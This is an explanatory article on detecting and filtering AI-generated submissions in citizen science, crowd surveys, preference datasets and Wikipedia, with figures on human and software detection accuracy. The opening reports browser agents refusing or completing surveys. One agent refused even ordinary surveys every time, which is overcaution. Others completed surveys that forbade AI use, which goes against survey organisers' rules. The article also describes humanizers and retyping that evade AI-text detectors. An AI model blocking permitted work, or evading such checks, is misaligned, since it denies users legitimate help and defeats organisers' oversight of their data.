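A written rule against AI use can also stop some AI agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested browser agents, which are AI tools that operate websites for a user. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but never did so in 30 attempts when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7 out of 30, while Google's Gemini agent refused both versions every time. These results make the request worth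 the small effort of adding it, though a determined user could choose an agent that ignores it.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowds, and 44 of those had noticed LLM-generated responses. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported this more often, at 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Of the 44, 41 had expected the problem, and 31 of those had taken precautions. About two-thirds of the 31 used warnings, and slightly fewer used attention checks, simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. A third disabled copy and paste, and a fifth used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block bots. Half of the ten who expected the problem but took no precautions were unsure what to do. Nine of the 155 respondents used generative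 AI to answer this survey, which had no rule against it.

Commercial labelling firms rarely publish comparable figures. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but gave no rate. Mercor, which supplies such workers, forbids LLM use in its contracts and says it removes anyone it confirms has used one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the researchers caught an annotator using an LLM while piloting a task comparing research plans. They added warnings and had the annotation service enforce a strict ban.

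ICML's reviewers had more reason than most to follow the rules, because their own papers were at stake. Everyone under the LLM ban had either chosen it or said they would accept it. Even so, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports 795 LLM-assisted reviews by 506 of these people. That was about 1% of all reviews, but the rate among reviewers under the ban was higher, because the total included reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs. The organisers' detection method was also easy to evade and publicly known for most of the review period. They judged only whether reviewers had used an LLM, not their intentions.

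### What contributors gain by cheating

Volunteers on a wildlife site earn no money from a fake, but they may gain admiration for a beautiful picture or a rare species on their list. When the Irish Examiner reported on the problem, just 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist carried a flag for AI use, though that counts only the images somebody noticed. A clear rule should work well with volunteers who edit their pictures in good faith, because they lose very little by uploading the unedited version.

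Paid workers can earn the same money for less effort by using a chatbot, though they may not save much time. In the 2023 experiments, workers who admitted using ChatGPT finished about 22% faster, but in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected LLM users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The second difference could be chance, but it suggests that some people use a chatbot to avoid thinking rather than to finish sooner.

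Insecure work adds to the temptation to use AI. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a Mercor worker under the pseudonym Katya. Her first project stopped after two days, and managers soon cancelled it. When another offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed, she took it and worked until she had to sleep. The feature does not accuse her of using AI, but people in her position have good reason to complete as much work as they can before it disappears. A contractor who lost a job for using AI told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

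Better pay and more interesting tasks might therefore work better than another warning. A few of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues thought so, but neither set of experiments tested higher hourly pay. A ban on AI would also miss some careless raters. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random, without using a chatbot.

### Proof of origin for a photograph

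Organisers who don't want to rely on a contributor's word can ask for provenance, meaning evidence of where a file came from and any changes made to it.

Cameras and phones store metadata in each picture file, usually the date, time, camera model and exposure settings, and often the location. Metadata that matches a reported sighting makes the report more plausible, and reviewers can ask the contributor about any contradiction. eBird asks contributors to preserve metadata and expects to need it more for verifying images. *Challenges in Using AI-Based Citizen-Generated Plant Observations as Forensic Evidence* (2025) argues that officials need both device metadata and the contributor's identity to use plant records in investigations. However, anyone can rewrite metadata with free software. Honest people also lose it when they take a screenshot or send a photo through some messaging apps, and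 others turn off location for privacy. Rejecting every photo without metadata would therefore exclude honest contributors without stopping a careful forger.

An original file is better evidence against retouching, because reviewers can compare it with the edited version. One participant in *AI edited vs AI generated images* wanted users to post the unaltered photo beside any AI-edited one. The most informative original is a raw file, which holds the sensor's readings before the camera processes them into a picture and is harder to fake convincingly than an ordinary picture file. But a forger can photograph a fake animal on a screen and get a genuine original file. An iNaturalist curator in the same discussion had seen a few photos clearly taken of computer screens or televisions. Some contributors no longer have the original, and many phone users never save raw files. Another participant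 asked for "best practices, not barriers", since a phone is the only camera many observers can afford.

Signed content credentials are a tamper-evident record attached to a file. The camera calculates a short code, called a hash, from the picture and signs it with a secret digital key. If anyone changes the picture, the hash no longer matches. Editing programs that support the system can add signed entries listing what they changed. A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. Forgers could sign other fakes if they stole a key or found a flaw in a camera's software. More often, the credentials disappear when a website or app saves a new copy. Many cameras and phones cannot create them, so requiring them would exclude people with older or cheaper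 equipment.

Generator watermarks are evidence that AI was used, not that a picture is authentic. Some companies' tools hide a pattern in the pixels of every picture they produce, and matching software can look for it. Finding a watermark is good evidence that the tool handled the picture, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. A missing watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one and later editing can damage it. Someone could also run another person's genuine photo through an AI editor to make it look suspicious. Watermark checks exclude fewer people than the other methods, but they can flag honest photographers who didn't realise that an editing button used generative AI.

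Identity checks, such as reviewing documents or holding a video interview, establish who opened an account. They make it harder for one person to run a hundred accounts, but they do not show who did a particular piece of work. An AI interviewed Katya on camera, and her contract required a background check and monitoring software. Mercor has still had to remove workers for using LLMs. People can also rent out or share an account that has passed these checks.

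A good track record is even weaker evidence. Every participant in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, including the Mechanical Turk group, in which more than four-fifths appeared to use LLMs. About 41% of that group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Stricter checks would exclude people who lack suitable documents or won't install monitoring software, and would probably deter many casual volunteers, such as people reporting a bird sighting.

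### Why a vote has no original

A reviewer can ask for the version of a photograph that existed before it was uploaded, but a preference vote has no earlier version to ask for. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is also typically no "true label" to check the vote against.

A rater's vote may not reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people often form preferences while answering the question. It cites a 1964 study in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart. In the paper's own analysis of existing datasets, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

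Asking raters to vote again produces a second vote, not a record of how they made the first. The second vote can still be informative when one answer is clearly better, since Ghafouri and colleagues expect those preferences to be fairly stable. When the answers are close in quality, an honest rater may change their mind, while someone who asks the same chatbot twice may look more consistent.

Organisers can instead ask for evidence of how the rater reached the decision. *PrivacyAlign* required a written reason for every choice, and Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. But a chatbot can write the reason, and a screen recording won't show a rater getting help on a phone. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest supervised sessions when human judgement is crucial. These make outside help much harder to use, but they also limit the project to people willing to work under supervision,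 who may be fewer and less varied than the crowd the organisers wanted to hear from.

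## Filtering implausible records and sending them to human reviewers

Even with clear rules, organisers of a large project receive far more material than people can inspect. eBird held about 2 billion bird observations by January 2026, according to Birding Wire (2026), roughly four times as many as in March 2018. Software flags the unlikely ones for volunteers to examine.

### How eBird's filters work

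An eBird filter is a table of limits for one region. It lists the highest count of each species that local experts expect at each time of year, and the software flags any report above that number. In eBird's example, Lubbock County in Texas, the limit for Chihuahuan ravens is 10, so the software flags a report of 11. It also flags a report of 51 horned larks in June. Common ravens have a limit of zero all year, so the software flags every report of them. Barn swallows have a limit of zero only in winter.

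eBird's flag appears while the observer is still filling in the list. Christopher Wood of eBird told Canadian parliamentarians (openparliament.ca) that most sightings come from phones, so the app can ask for a photo or sound recording straight away. eBird tells observers to count again and explain their method, and not to lower a high count just because it was flagged.

Volunteers with local knowledge set the limits, and in some regions they revise them weekly. They have to balance missing errors against reviewing correct records unnecessarily. Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* explains that they may tighten the filters during events that attract beginners, who may, for example, report a red-headed woodpecker after seeing the more common red-bellied woodpecker. Filters that cover large regions can flag correct records, because a bird that is normal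 on a mountain may be unusual in the valley below. A volunteer interviewed by the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources took over about 20 regional filters in 2015 and hoped to divide them into smaller areas. Filtering by elevation as well would reduce false flags in the Blue Ridge Mountains.

The limits also have to change as bird populations change. FeederWatch is a related project that counts birds at garden feeders. Its *Confirming rare birds and high counts* describes how staff changed their lists as the Eurasian collared dove spread across the United States, so that they wouldn't keep asking people to confirm a bird that had become common. Whenever a volunteer updates an eBird filter, the software rechecks all earlier records from the region against it, so an old record can get its first flag years after someone submitted it.

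### What reviewers do with a flag

eBird keeps a flagged observation out of public view until a volunteer reviewer has looked at it. The reviewer reads the notes, examines any photo or recording, and may email the observer for more detail. eBird asks for a description that rules out similar species, not just a note such as "seen well", and for an exceptionally rare bird it may accept only a clear photo or recording. The reviewer then marks the record "Accepted", which makes it public, or "Unconfirmed", which leaves it visible only to the people who reported it.

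Reviewers are supposed to weigh the evidence against the rarity of the report. They don't do this with a formula, but Bayes' rule describes the same reasoning:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the bird was there) / P(evidence if it was not)

As an illustration, suppose the odds that a reported sighting of a rare bird is real are 1 to 1,000 before anyone sees the photo. If such a photo is 20,000 times as likely to turn up when the bird was there as when it wasn't, it raises the odds to 20 to 1 in favour. If AI tools make convincing false photos more common and that ratio falls to 200, the same photo raises the odds only to 1 to 5, and the reviewer should ask for other evidence. A photo that would have settled the matter ten years ago may therefore no longer be enough.

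Detailed figures on this review work are several years old. In 2017, the filters flagged 4,107,757 observations, or 4.6% of those submitted. Reviewers accepted 57.4% of them and rejected the rest. There were a little over 2,000 reviewers, so each had an average of about 2,000 flagged records. Between 2002 and early 2018, reviewers examined almost 23 million observations in about 190,000 hours, an average of roughly 30 seconds per record.

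Reviewers probably rejected some real sightings and accepted some false ones, so the 42.6% rejection rate is not an error rate. Review times also vary widely between regions, which the average doesn't show. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, and the queue lists the newest records first, so older ones can wait a long time. Well-documented records may take a week or two.

Photos and recordings have an extra check that does not depend on the filters. Volunteer editors, and anyone who submitted at least 100 complete lists in the previous year, can report a file that seems misidentified. The report sends the record to the local reviewer, even if the species and count were normal.

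### Labels, hidden files and suspended accounts

The species filters were built for mistaken identifications, so eBird and iNaturalist added separate measures for AI-generated and heavily edited files.

| Measure | What it is for | What happens | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBird "Over-edited" tag | Real media with too much editing | The file stays public and searchable, with a label | Request re-evaluation or upload a less edited version |
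| eBird "Artificial" tag | AI-generated media, or edits so heavy that the file is no longer reliable | Only the contributor and Cornell Lab staff can see the file | Request re-evaluation |
| iNaturalist "Artificially Generated Content" flag | Media that is wholly or mostly AI-generated | A placeholder replaces the file, and the observation becomes Casual | Comment on the flag or contact iNaturalist |
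| iNaturalist accuracy vote | Mostly real media that editing has made inaccurate | The file stays visible, but the observation can become Casual | Other users can vote the opposite way |

On eBird, curators and reviewers apply the tags, and ordinary users can only report a file. On iNaturalist, a user can apply the flag, which hides the picture before a curator reviews it. This stops a fake from gathering confirmations in the meantime, but a flag applied by mistake or out of spite hides a genuine picture until someone resolves it. The photographer may then need to provide the original outside the site, because uploading strips signed content credentials, according to a participant in the iNaturalist forum thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*.

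Both sites mostly downgrade files rather than delete them. That makes mistakes easier to reverse and keeps examples that curators can compare with later submissions. It also preserves honest but spoiled photos for uses where the spoiled details don't matter. However, anyone training a model has to read the labels and decide what to do with each. eBird says that tags change how its tools and scientific outputs use a file, but doesn't say whether a photo tagged Over-edited can still train Merlin.

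eBird takes no further action over a single file that the contributor corrects after a message. Several Artificial tags, or a refusal to fix the files, can lead eBird to hide all of an account's lists and media. It treats an AI-generated photo offered as proof of a rarity as a falsified record, and it has no tolerance for deliberate falsification. iNaturalist normally warns people before suspending them and asks users who flag a picture to leave a civil comment explaining why.

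This order seems sensible because many people edit their photos in good faith. But it gives a deliberate forger one attempt without penalty, and the forger learns from the explanation which detail exposed the fake.

### Wikipedia's rules for LLM text

Developers commonly train LLMs on Wikipedia, so its volunteer editors also maintain training data. Since March 2026, the English edition has largely prohibited editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them for light copy-editing and, under separate rules, to translate articles from other language editions, as long as a person checks the result.

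A Chinese-language report by 蕃新聞 (Yam News, 2026) describes how volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group founded in 2023, find AI-written passages in Wikipedia. They look for phrases and formatting typical of AI writing, then check whether the cited sources support the text. If the sources don't, the volunteers look up who added the passage and check that editor's other recent contributions. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real German and French sources that had little to do with the text, and the French one was about a different organism.

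Wikipedia editors used to judge how far to trust a new contributor partly by the quality of their prose. Sage Ross, a longtime editor quoted in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), thinks AI has made this unreliable. Ross finds that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a specific claim to a specific source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, found this kind of failure in every student text that a detector had flagged. But he had reason to search the flagged texts closely, and he doesn't compare them with unflagged ones.

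Editors can remove suspect text in several ways:

- *Speedy deletion.* An administrator can delete a whole page that shows clear signs of unreviewed LLM output, such as a leftover chatbot reply, strange markup or references to works that don't exist. Editors must first rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links. One bad citation is not enough, and neither is a detector score, however high. The page's creator can object on the discussion page, and after deletion can ask the administrator to reconsider or request a formal review.
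- *Presumptive removal.* Editors can remove a person's past contributions without checking each one, under the guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*. The person must have been using AI and must be blocked for it, be inactive, or have agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, other editors must first agree on a noticeboard. The removed edits must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated.
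- *Ordinary editing or discussion.* Editors correct or cut a passage themselves, or take the case to a noticeboard for AI problems.

If the person is the only significant author of an article, presumptive removal begins with a notice on the page. If nobody takes the notice down within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case and deletes the article. Anyone can restore removed text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it. This moves the work from the people cleaning up to the people who want to keep the text. The process probably also removes some accurate, human-written passages.

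Editors accepted that drawback because of their workload. Brooks et al. (2024) ran two detectors on new English Wikipedia articles and flagged over 5% of them, using settings that wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports a similar share, 178 of 3,078, for articles written through its own programmes since 2022. A chatbot can write an article in seconds, but an editor may need hours to find and read a dozen sources. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that editors need to be able to delete bogus material as quickly as others can generate it.

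Reviewers can save some of this effort by investigating who produced the text. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors examined an organisation that paid contractors to translate articles. They found that it had told the contractors to paste text into popular LLMs and check the output, but errors still reached Wikipedia. Once editors knew the common source, they could look through the organisation's other articles for the same faults.

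Wikipedia also tries to catch AI-generated text before people publish it. Since 24 September 2026, its visual editor has warned people by default when they paste a long enough passage that carries hidden information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can remove the text or keep it, but the editor asks for a reason if they keep it. People can avoid the warning by retyping the passage or by pasting it through a program that strips the hidden information.

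### Fakes that look ordinary

A false report of three robins in a suburban garden in May will not exceed any eBird limit. In the preprint *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Henry Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested how many such reports get through. In early 2017, they created 196 imaginary birdwatchers and submitted invented lists in their names, placing the sightings at or near locations where real users had recently reported birds. Most of the species were normal for the place and date, but each imaginary birdwatcher also reported one bird slightly outside its expected range or season.

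The university's ethics board later barred the researchers from using part of the data. eBird accepted all 19,295 of the remaining invented observations that were within its limits. Reviewers accepted 27 of the 93 that were just outside them. The other 66 never became public, in some cases apparently because nobody had looked at them. The researchers removed all the records from eBird in January 2020.

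The result for ordinary records is hard to dispute. Creating them required only some knowledge of which birds live where, not AI. The lists had no photos, so the test doesn't show how often users would report a generated picture of a common bird. It also doesn't show how many false records real birdwatchers submit. However, Streby and colleagues cite a study in which, in some circumstances, up to 71.4% of the photos attached to expected species showed that the observer was wrong.

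Their other main conclusion, an estimate that eBird accepts at most 29% of true but unexpected sightings, is weaker. It is based on reviewers accepting 27 of the 93 borderline fakes. But those sightings were false, and the imaginary birdwatchers answered questions with prepared responses. Someone who really saw the bird may have a photo or a better description. In the same year, reviewers accepted 57.4% of all flagged records. But Streby and colleagues are right that a filter can hide real change. If a species moves into a new area and reviewers reject the early reports, the map won't show it there until someone raises the filter's limit.

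They also claim that rejected records usually disappear permanently from the observer's account. But under eBird's current guidance, reviewers can't change a contributor's records, and an unconfirmed record stays in the account until its owner changes it. If these records are kept, researchers can recover early sightings that later prove correct.

The pictures are also getting better. The mantis specialist Kris Anderson has documented two AI-generated mantises on iNaturalist. The first had obvious anatomical impossibilities. The second, a dead leaf mantis supposedly found in Malaysia, was much more plausible, and in *Synthetic Species in Practice* (2026) he warns that non-specialists might miss such fakes. His two papers came out less than four months apart, but two pictures can't establish how fast the fakes are improving, since different people may have used different tools. They also don't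 show how common such fakes are. One participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* objected that Anderson's first paper was an opinion piece with no study behind it.

Another participant argued that an iNaturalist record is harder to fake than it looks. The season, location, habitat and background must all fit the organism, and the account's records must make sense together, without implying impossible journeys, for example. If one detail is wrong, an identifier may look through the whole account. These checks should catch many careless fakes. But for a common species, anyone can copy a suitable date and place from the site's maps, much as Streby and colleagues did on eBird.

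Reviewers look hardest at reports of rare species, which people who want attention usually claim to have seen. But someone who wants to damage a training set does not need to claim a rarity. The species most at risk are those that are expected in an area but seldom photographed, such as a drab local insect, because a filter built around rarity will let the fakes through and there are few real pictures to dilute them.

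### Filtering prompts, answers and preferences

Organisers of a preference dataset can use similar filters for prompts and written answers. They might flag a reply in the wrong language, identical text from several accounts, or a 600-word answer submitted 20 seconds after the question appeared. Reviewers can then check factual claims by opening the sources, as Wikipedia's editors do. These checks will find careless copying, but an accurate and relevant chatbot answer will pass unless the contributor submits it suspiciously fast.

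Filtering the votes themselves is much riskier. A vote against the majority is the obvious equivalent of an unexpected bird sighting, but many such votes come from people who have different tastes.

Say 1,000 people each judge 20 pairs of answers, one formal and one friendly. Of these people, 900 choose the formal answer 80% of the time. The other 100 have different ideas about good manners and choose the friendly answer 80% of the time. Overall, the formal answers get about 74% of the votes. The organisers then remove anyone who sided with the majority in fewer than 10 of the 20 pairs. If the votes are independent, this rule will remove, on average, fewer than one of the 900 and more than 99 of the 100.

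Agreement with the majority then rises from 74% to 80%, so the dataset looks cleaner even though none of its contributors cheated. A contributor who lets a chatbot choose the formal answer every time would have passed with a perfect score.

Real minorities are rarely so distinct, and a milder rule would remove fewer of them. But filtering out raters can change a dataset's majority verdicts in practice, as Ghafouri and colleagues' removal of inconsistent raters shows, although inconsistency is different from disagreement.

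It is safer to keep the unusual vote and label it, as eBird does with "Unconfirmed" records. Organisers can then look for the same preference among other people who share the contributor's language or background, and compare new votes with that group's before comparing them with the whole crowd's. FeederWatch could wait for the collared dove to become common, but organisers should not wait for a minority preference to become popular, because it may never do so and still be worth recording.

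### Asking for a reason

A reviewer who doubts a vote can ask the contributor to explain it. Specific questions work best, such as which sentence made one answer worse, because a reply like "It was clearer" gives the reviewer little to check. If the contributor objects to a joke that the rejected answer doesn't contain, the reviewer has reason to doubt that they read it. A good explanation can also justify a vote that looked odd. For example, a contributor might point out that the popular answer uses a form of address that would be rude to an older person in their language.

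An LLM can now justify either answer in seconds, and its explanation will probably read better than an honest person's hurried note. If reviewers reward polished explanations, they will favour chatbot users over people writing in a second language. Honest reasons are not very reliable either, since participants in Wu's experiment often explained choices they had never made.

The reviewer could instead test the reason with another comparison. If a contributor says an answer was too formal, the reviewer can show them two versions that differ only in formality and see which they choose. A contributor who made up the explanation may contradict it, but one who pastes each new question into the same chatbot, along with the earlier reason, may still answer consistently.

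A short conversation is harder to fake, especially if the reviewer asks about details without warning. It takes far longer than the 30 seconds that eBird's reviewers spent on an average record, so organisers could do this for only a small share of votes. They should choose some of those votes at random, because if they question only people who disagree with the majority, minority raters will have to keep defending their opinions while chatbot users who vote with the majority go unquestioned.

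## Detecting generated text and images

Reviewers have time to question only a small share of contributors, so organisers would like to use software to choose which ones. A detector gives each submission a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of synthetic submissions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine submissions it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

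### What text detectors measure

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so other language models usually find its text easier to predict than a person's. Some detectors measure this with perplexity. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gave to word *i* after reading the words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A low value suggests that AI wrote the text. "Burstiness" is how much the predictability varies within a text, and it tends to be higher in human writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

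People who are still learning a language also write predictably, because they use common words and simple sentences. In an early test described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors flagged fewer of the exam essays after ChatGPT replaced their vocabulary with more native-sounding words, even though the essays then contained AI-written wording.

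### Accuracy on text

Current commercial detectors do much better on long, unedited text. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known writers and predated ChatGPT. Three leading models wrote the AI passages, either from a short request or in imitation of one of those writers.

| Type of error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
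|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text missed, short request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without error.

Answers in crowd-sourced datasets are often much shorter than 500 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on passages of under 50 words. GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of AI-written product reviews, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged 3% of human-written ones. Pangram missed at most 1.5% and wrongly flagged 2%. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities,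 recommends at least 300 words. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its false-positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only below that length.

Edited text is harder to judge because a detector may measure something other than what the project's rules prohibit. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the improved versions, and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on when the originals were published. Neither flagged any original from 2013–15. The flags on the improved versions were correct in that a model had reworked the text, but the detectors' scores couldn't show whether it had supplied the ideas or only the wording. In a project that allows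 AI grammar correction, a flag alone does not show that a contributor broke the rules.

Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written versions through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten texts. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that a different humanizer barely affected Pangram. A detector that works against one humanizer may therefore still fail against another.

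Organisers also need to know which verdicts they are counting as AI use. Both Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning partly AI-written. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers included mixed and low-confidence verdicts.

The evidence on second-language writers is less reassuring than Epoch AI's results for well-known authors. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to the editing company Wordvice before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, and the study did not include the commercial detectors.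 In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), three research detectors were 68% to 82% accurate on essays by German and Spanish speakers, and did worst on beginners' essays. A project with contributors from many countries should therefore test a detector on their writing before using it.

### Pasting, typing and timing

Researchers who run crowd studies seldom use detectors. Of the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed LLM-generated answers, only five had used one. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and the same number mentioned unusually fast completion.

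Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use, since the suspected LLM users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slower than other respondents. It is a better sign of carelessness, because someone who rates two long answers in four seconds hasn't read them.

Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, switches between browser tabs, and everything participants copied or pasted. They found pasting the most useful signal. A keystroke log can also show whether someone paused, deleted words and rephrased, as people usually do when composing an answer. But some people draft their answers in another program and paste them in, and others dictate.

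The error rates of these signals in that study are unknown because Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used an LLM. They tried to collect known cases by randomly assigning 88 students to use an LLM or not. But the students took the survey in person and behaved differently from online workers, who often visited other websites partway through.

### Traces in generated images

Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder then turns into pixels. The decoder can leave faint regularities that a camera would not produce. A detector learns to recognise these traces by comparing large sets of real and generated images, but it may also learn irrelevant differences. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) cites evidence that detectors learned to recognise compression when the real and generated training images had been compressed differently.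 *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on images from the internet.

Detectors also struggle with generators that were not in their training data. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free was 98.9% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator, but only 72.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. A likely reason, described in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, is that a detector learns the traces of particular generators and classifies everything else as real, including images from generators it wasn't trained on.

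Training a detector on more generators does not guarantee that it will recognize real photographs. In *SSAFE* (2026), one detector design correctly identified between 29.7% and 98.3% of modern real photographs as real, depending on its training data. The training set with the most generation methods produced the lowest rate.

Ordinary image processing causes further errors. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on real and generated images that had been compressed, resized, blurred or otherwise altered. It measured how often a detector scored a random generated image higher than a random real one, where guessing gives 50%. On the hardest altered images, the best off-the-shelf detector reached 55%, and the best detector trained on the paper's own data reached 75%. Much of the decline came from false alarms on real photographs. This matters for wildlife sites, where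 many honest contributors upload cropped and compressed phone pictures.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught an average of 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the real ones. Eight general-purpose AI models did better, at 52% and 6%. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. These models sometimes used information about news events. For example, one flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information is not much help with images unrelated to the news, such as a photograph of a moth on a wall.

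Most detectors also missed small edits to real photographs, such as the removal of two parked cars from a picture submitted to show that a fire hazard had been cleared. Retouched wildlife photos pose a similar problem because most of the picture is genuine.

Some developers report far better results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 96.6% on real images and images from 21 generators, for a detector that its developers keep updating. The developers ran this test themselves on an established benchmark, and all ten visual detectors in Yu and colleagues' study did better on such benchmarks than on the circulating images.

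iNaturalist's species-recognition model cannot fill the gap, because it does not test whether the organism in a picture existed. The forum thread *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test* concerns a generated picture that got past it.

### How well people recognise generated images

In *Revisiting the debate*, Campos, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) asked 621 people to rate nine AI-generated animal images from 1 ("completely false") to 5 ("real, only processed"). Six images averaged about 4 ("real but highly modified"). One showed a white leopard with horizontal stripes, an animal that does not exist, and 82% of people gave it the top rating. The survey contained no real photographs, so it could not distinguish people fooled by the fakes from people who rate nearly everything as real. The generators, DALL-E 2 and an early Midjourney, are also long out of date.

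Later studies mixed real and generated pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were right only 54% of the time. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference, because Pavão deliberately used difficult ones, and accuracy on individual generated images in the first study ranged from 32% to 99%.

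People can still misjudge whether media is AI-generated when they discuss it as a group. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studied a Reddit group whose members debate whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts with known answers, the group was right 72% of the time. It missed 20% of the AI posts and wrongly labeled 33% of the real ones as AI. Over the year, it became more likely to label real media as AI. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons tried to trace a picture to its source, while 70% relied on visible features such as lighting or anatomy.

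Professional experience doesn't always help people detect generated images. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists. When they didn't know that the set contained fakes, only 41% noticed AI-generated images. Once warned, they averaged 75% accuracy. Wildlife identifiers usually work without such a warning. Years of experience made no difference among the radiologists, but specialists in bones and muscles did better than the others. Detailed knowledge of one group of animals may similarly help wildlife identifiers, as it helped the mantis specialist who spotted two fakes on iNaturalist. Training can help too, at least among the intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026).

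*Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, posted on the iNaturalist forum in 2026, describes an informal demonstration. A user gave Gemini two of their own photographs, a sharp close-up of a moth and a slightly out-of-focus picture of a jumping spider that mimics ants. With a one-sentence request, Gemini produced a new picture from each. The new spider picture had the same kind of blur as the original and the grainy noise of a poor photograph.

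The user posted the originals and the generated pictures together and asked whether people could tell them apart. Everyone knew that two were fake, and nobody recorded a score, so the trial does not show how often identifiers would be fooled, but it does show that poor quality is no longer good evidence that a photograph is genuine. One participant wrote that they could no longer rely on their "too good to be genuine" test. Another suggested looking at a user's whole history, since a sudden run of perfect pictures would be suspicious. The user who ran the trial proposed a controlled version, in which iNaturalist staff would supervise test accounts and count how many generated records reached Research Grade.

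### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a project receives one million submissions and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are synthetic. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 of the synthetic submissions. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine submissions, which is 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged submissions, or about 8%, are synthetic.

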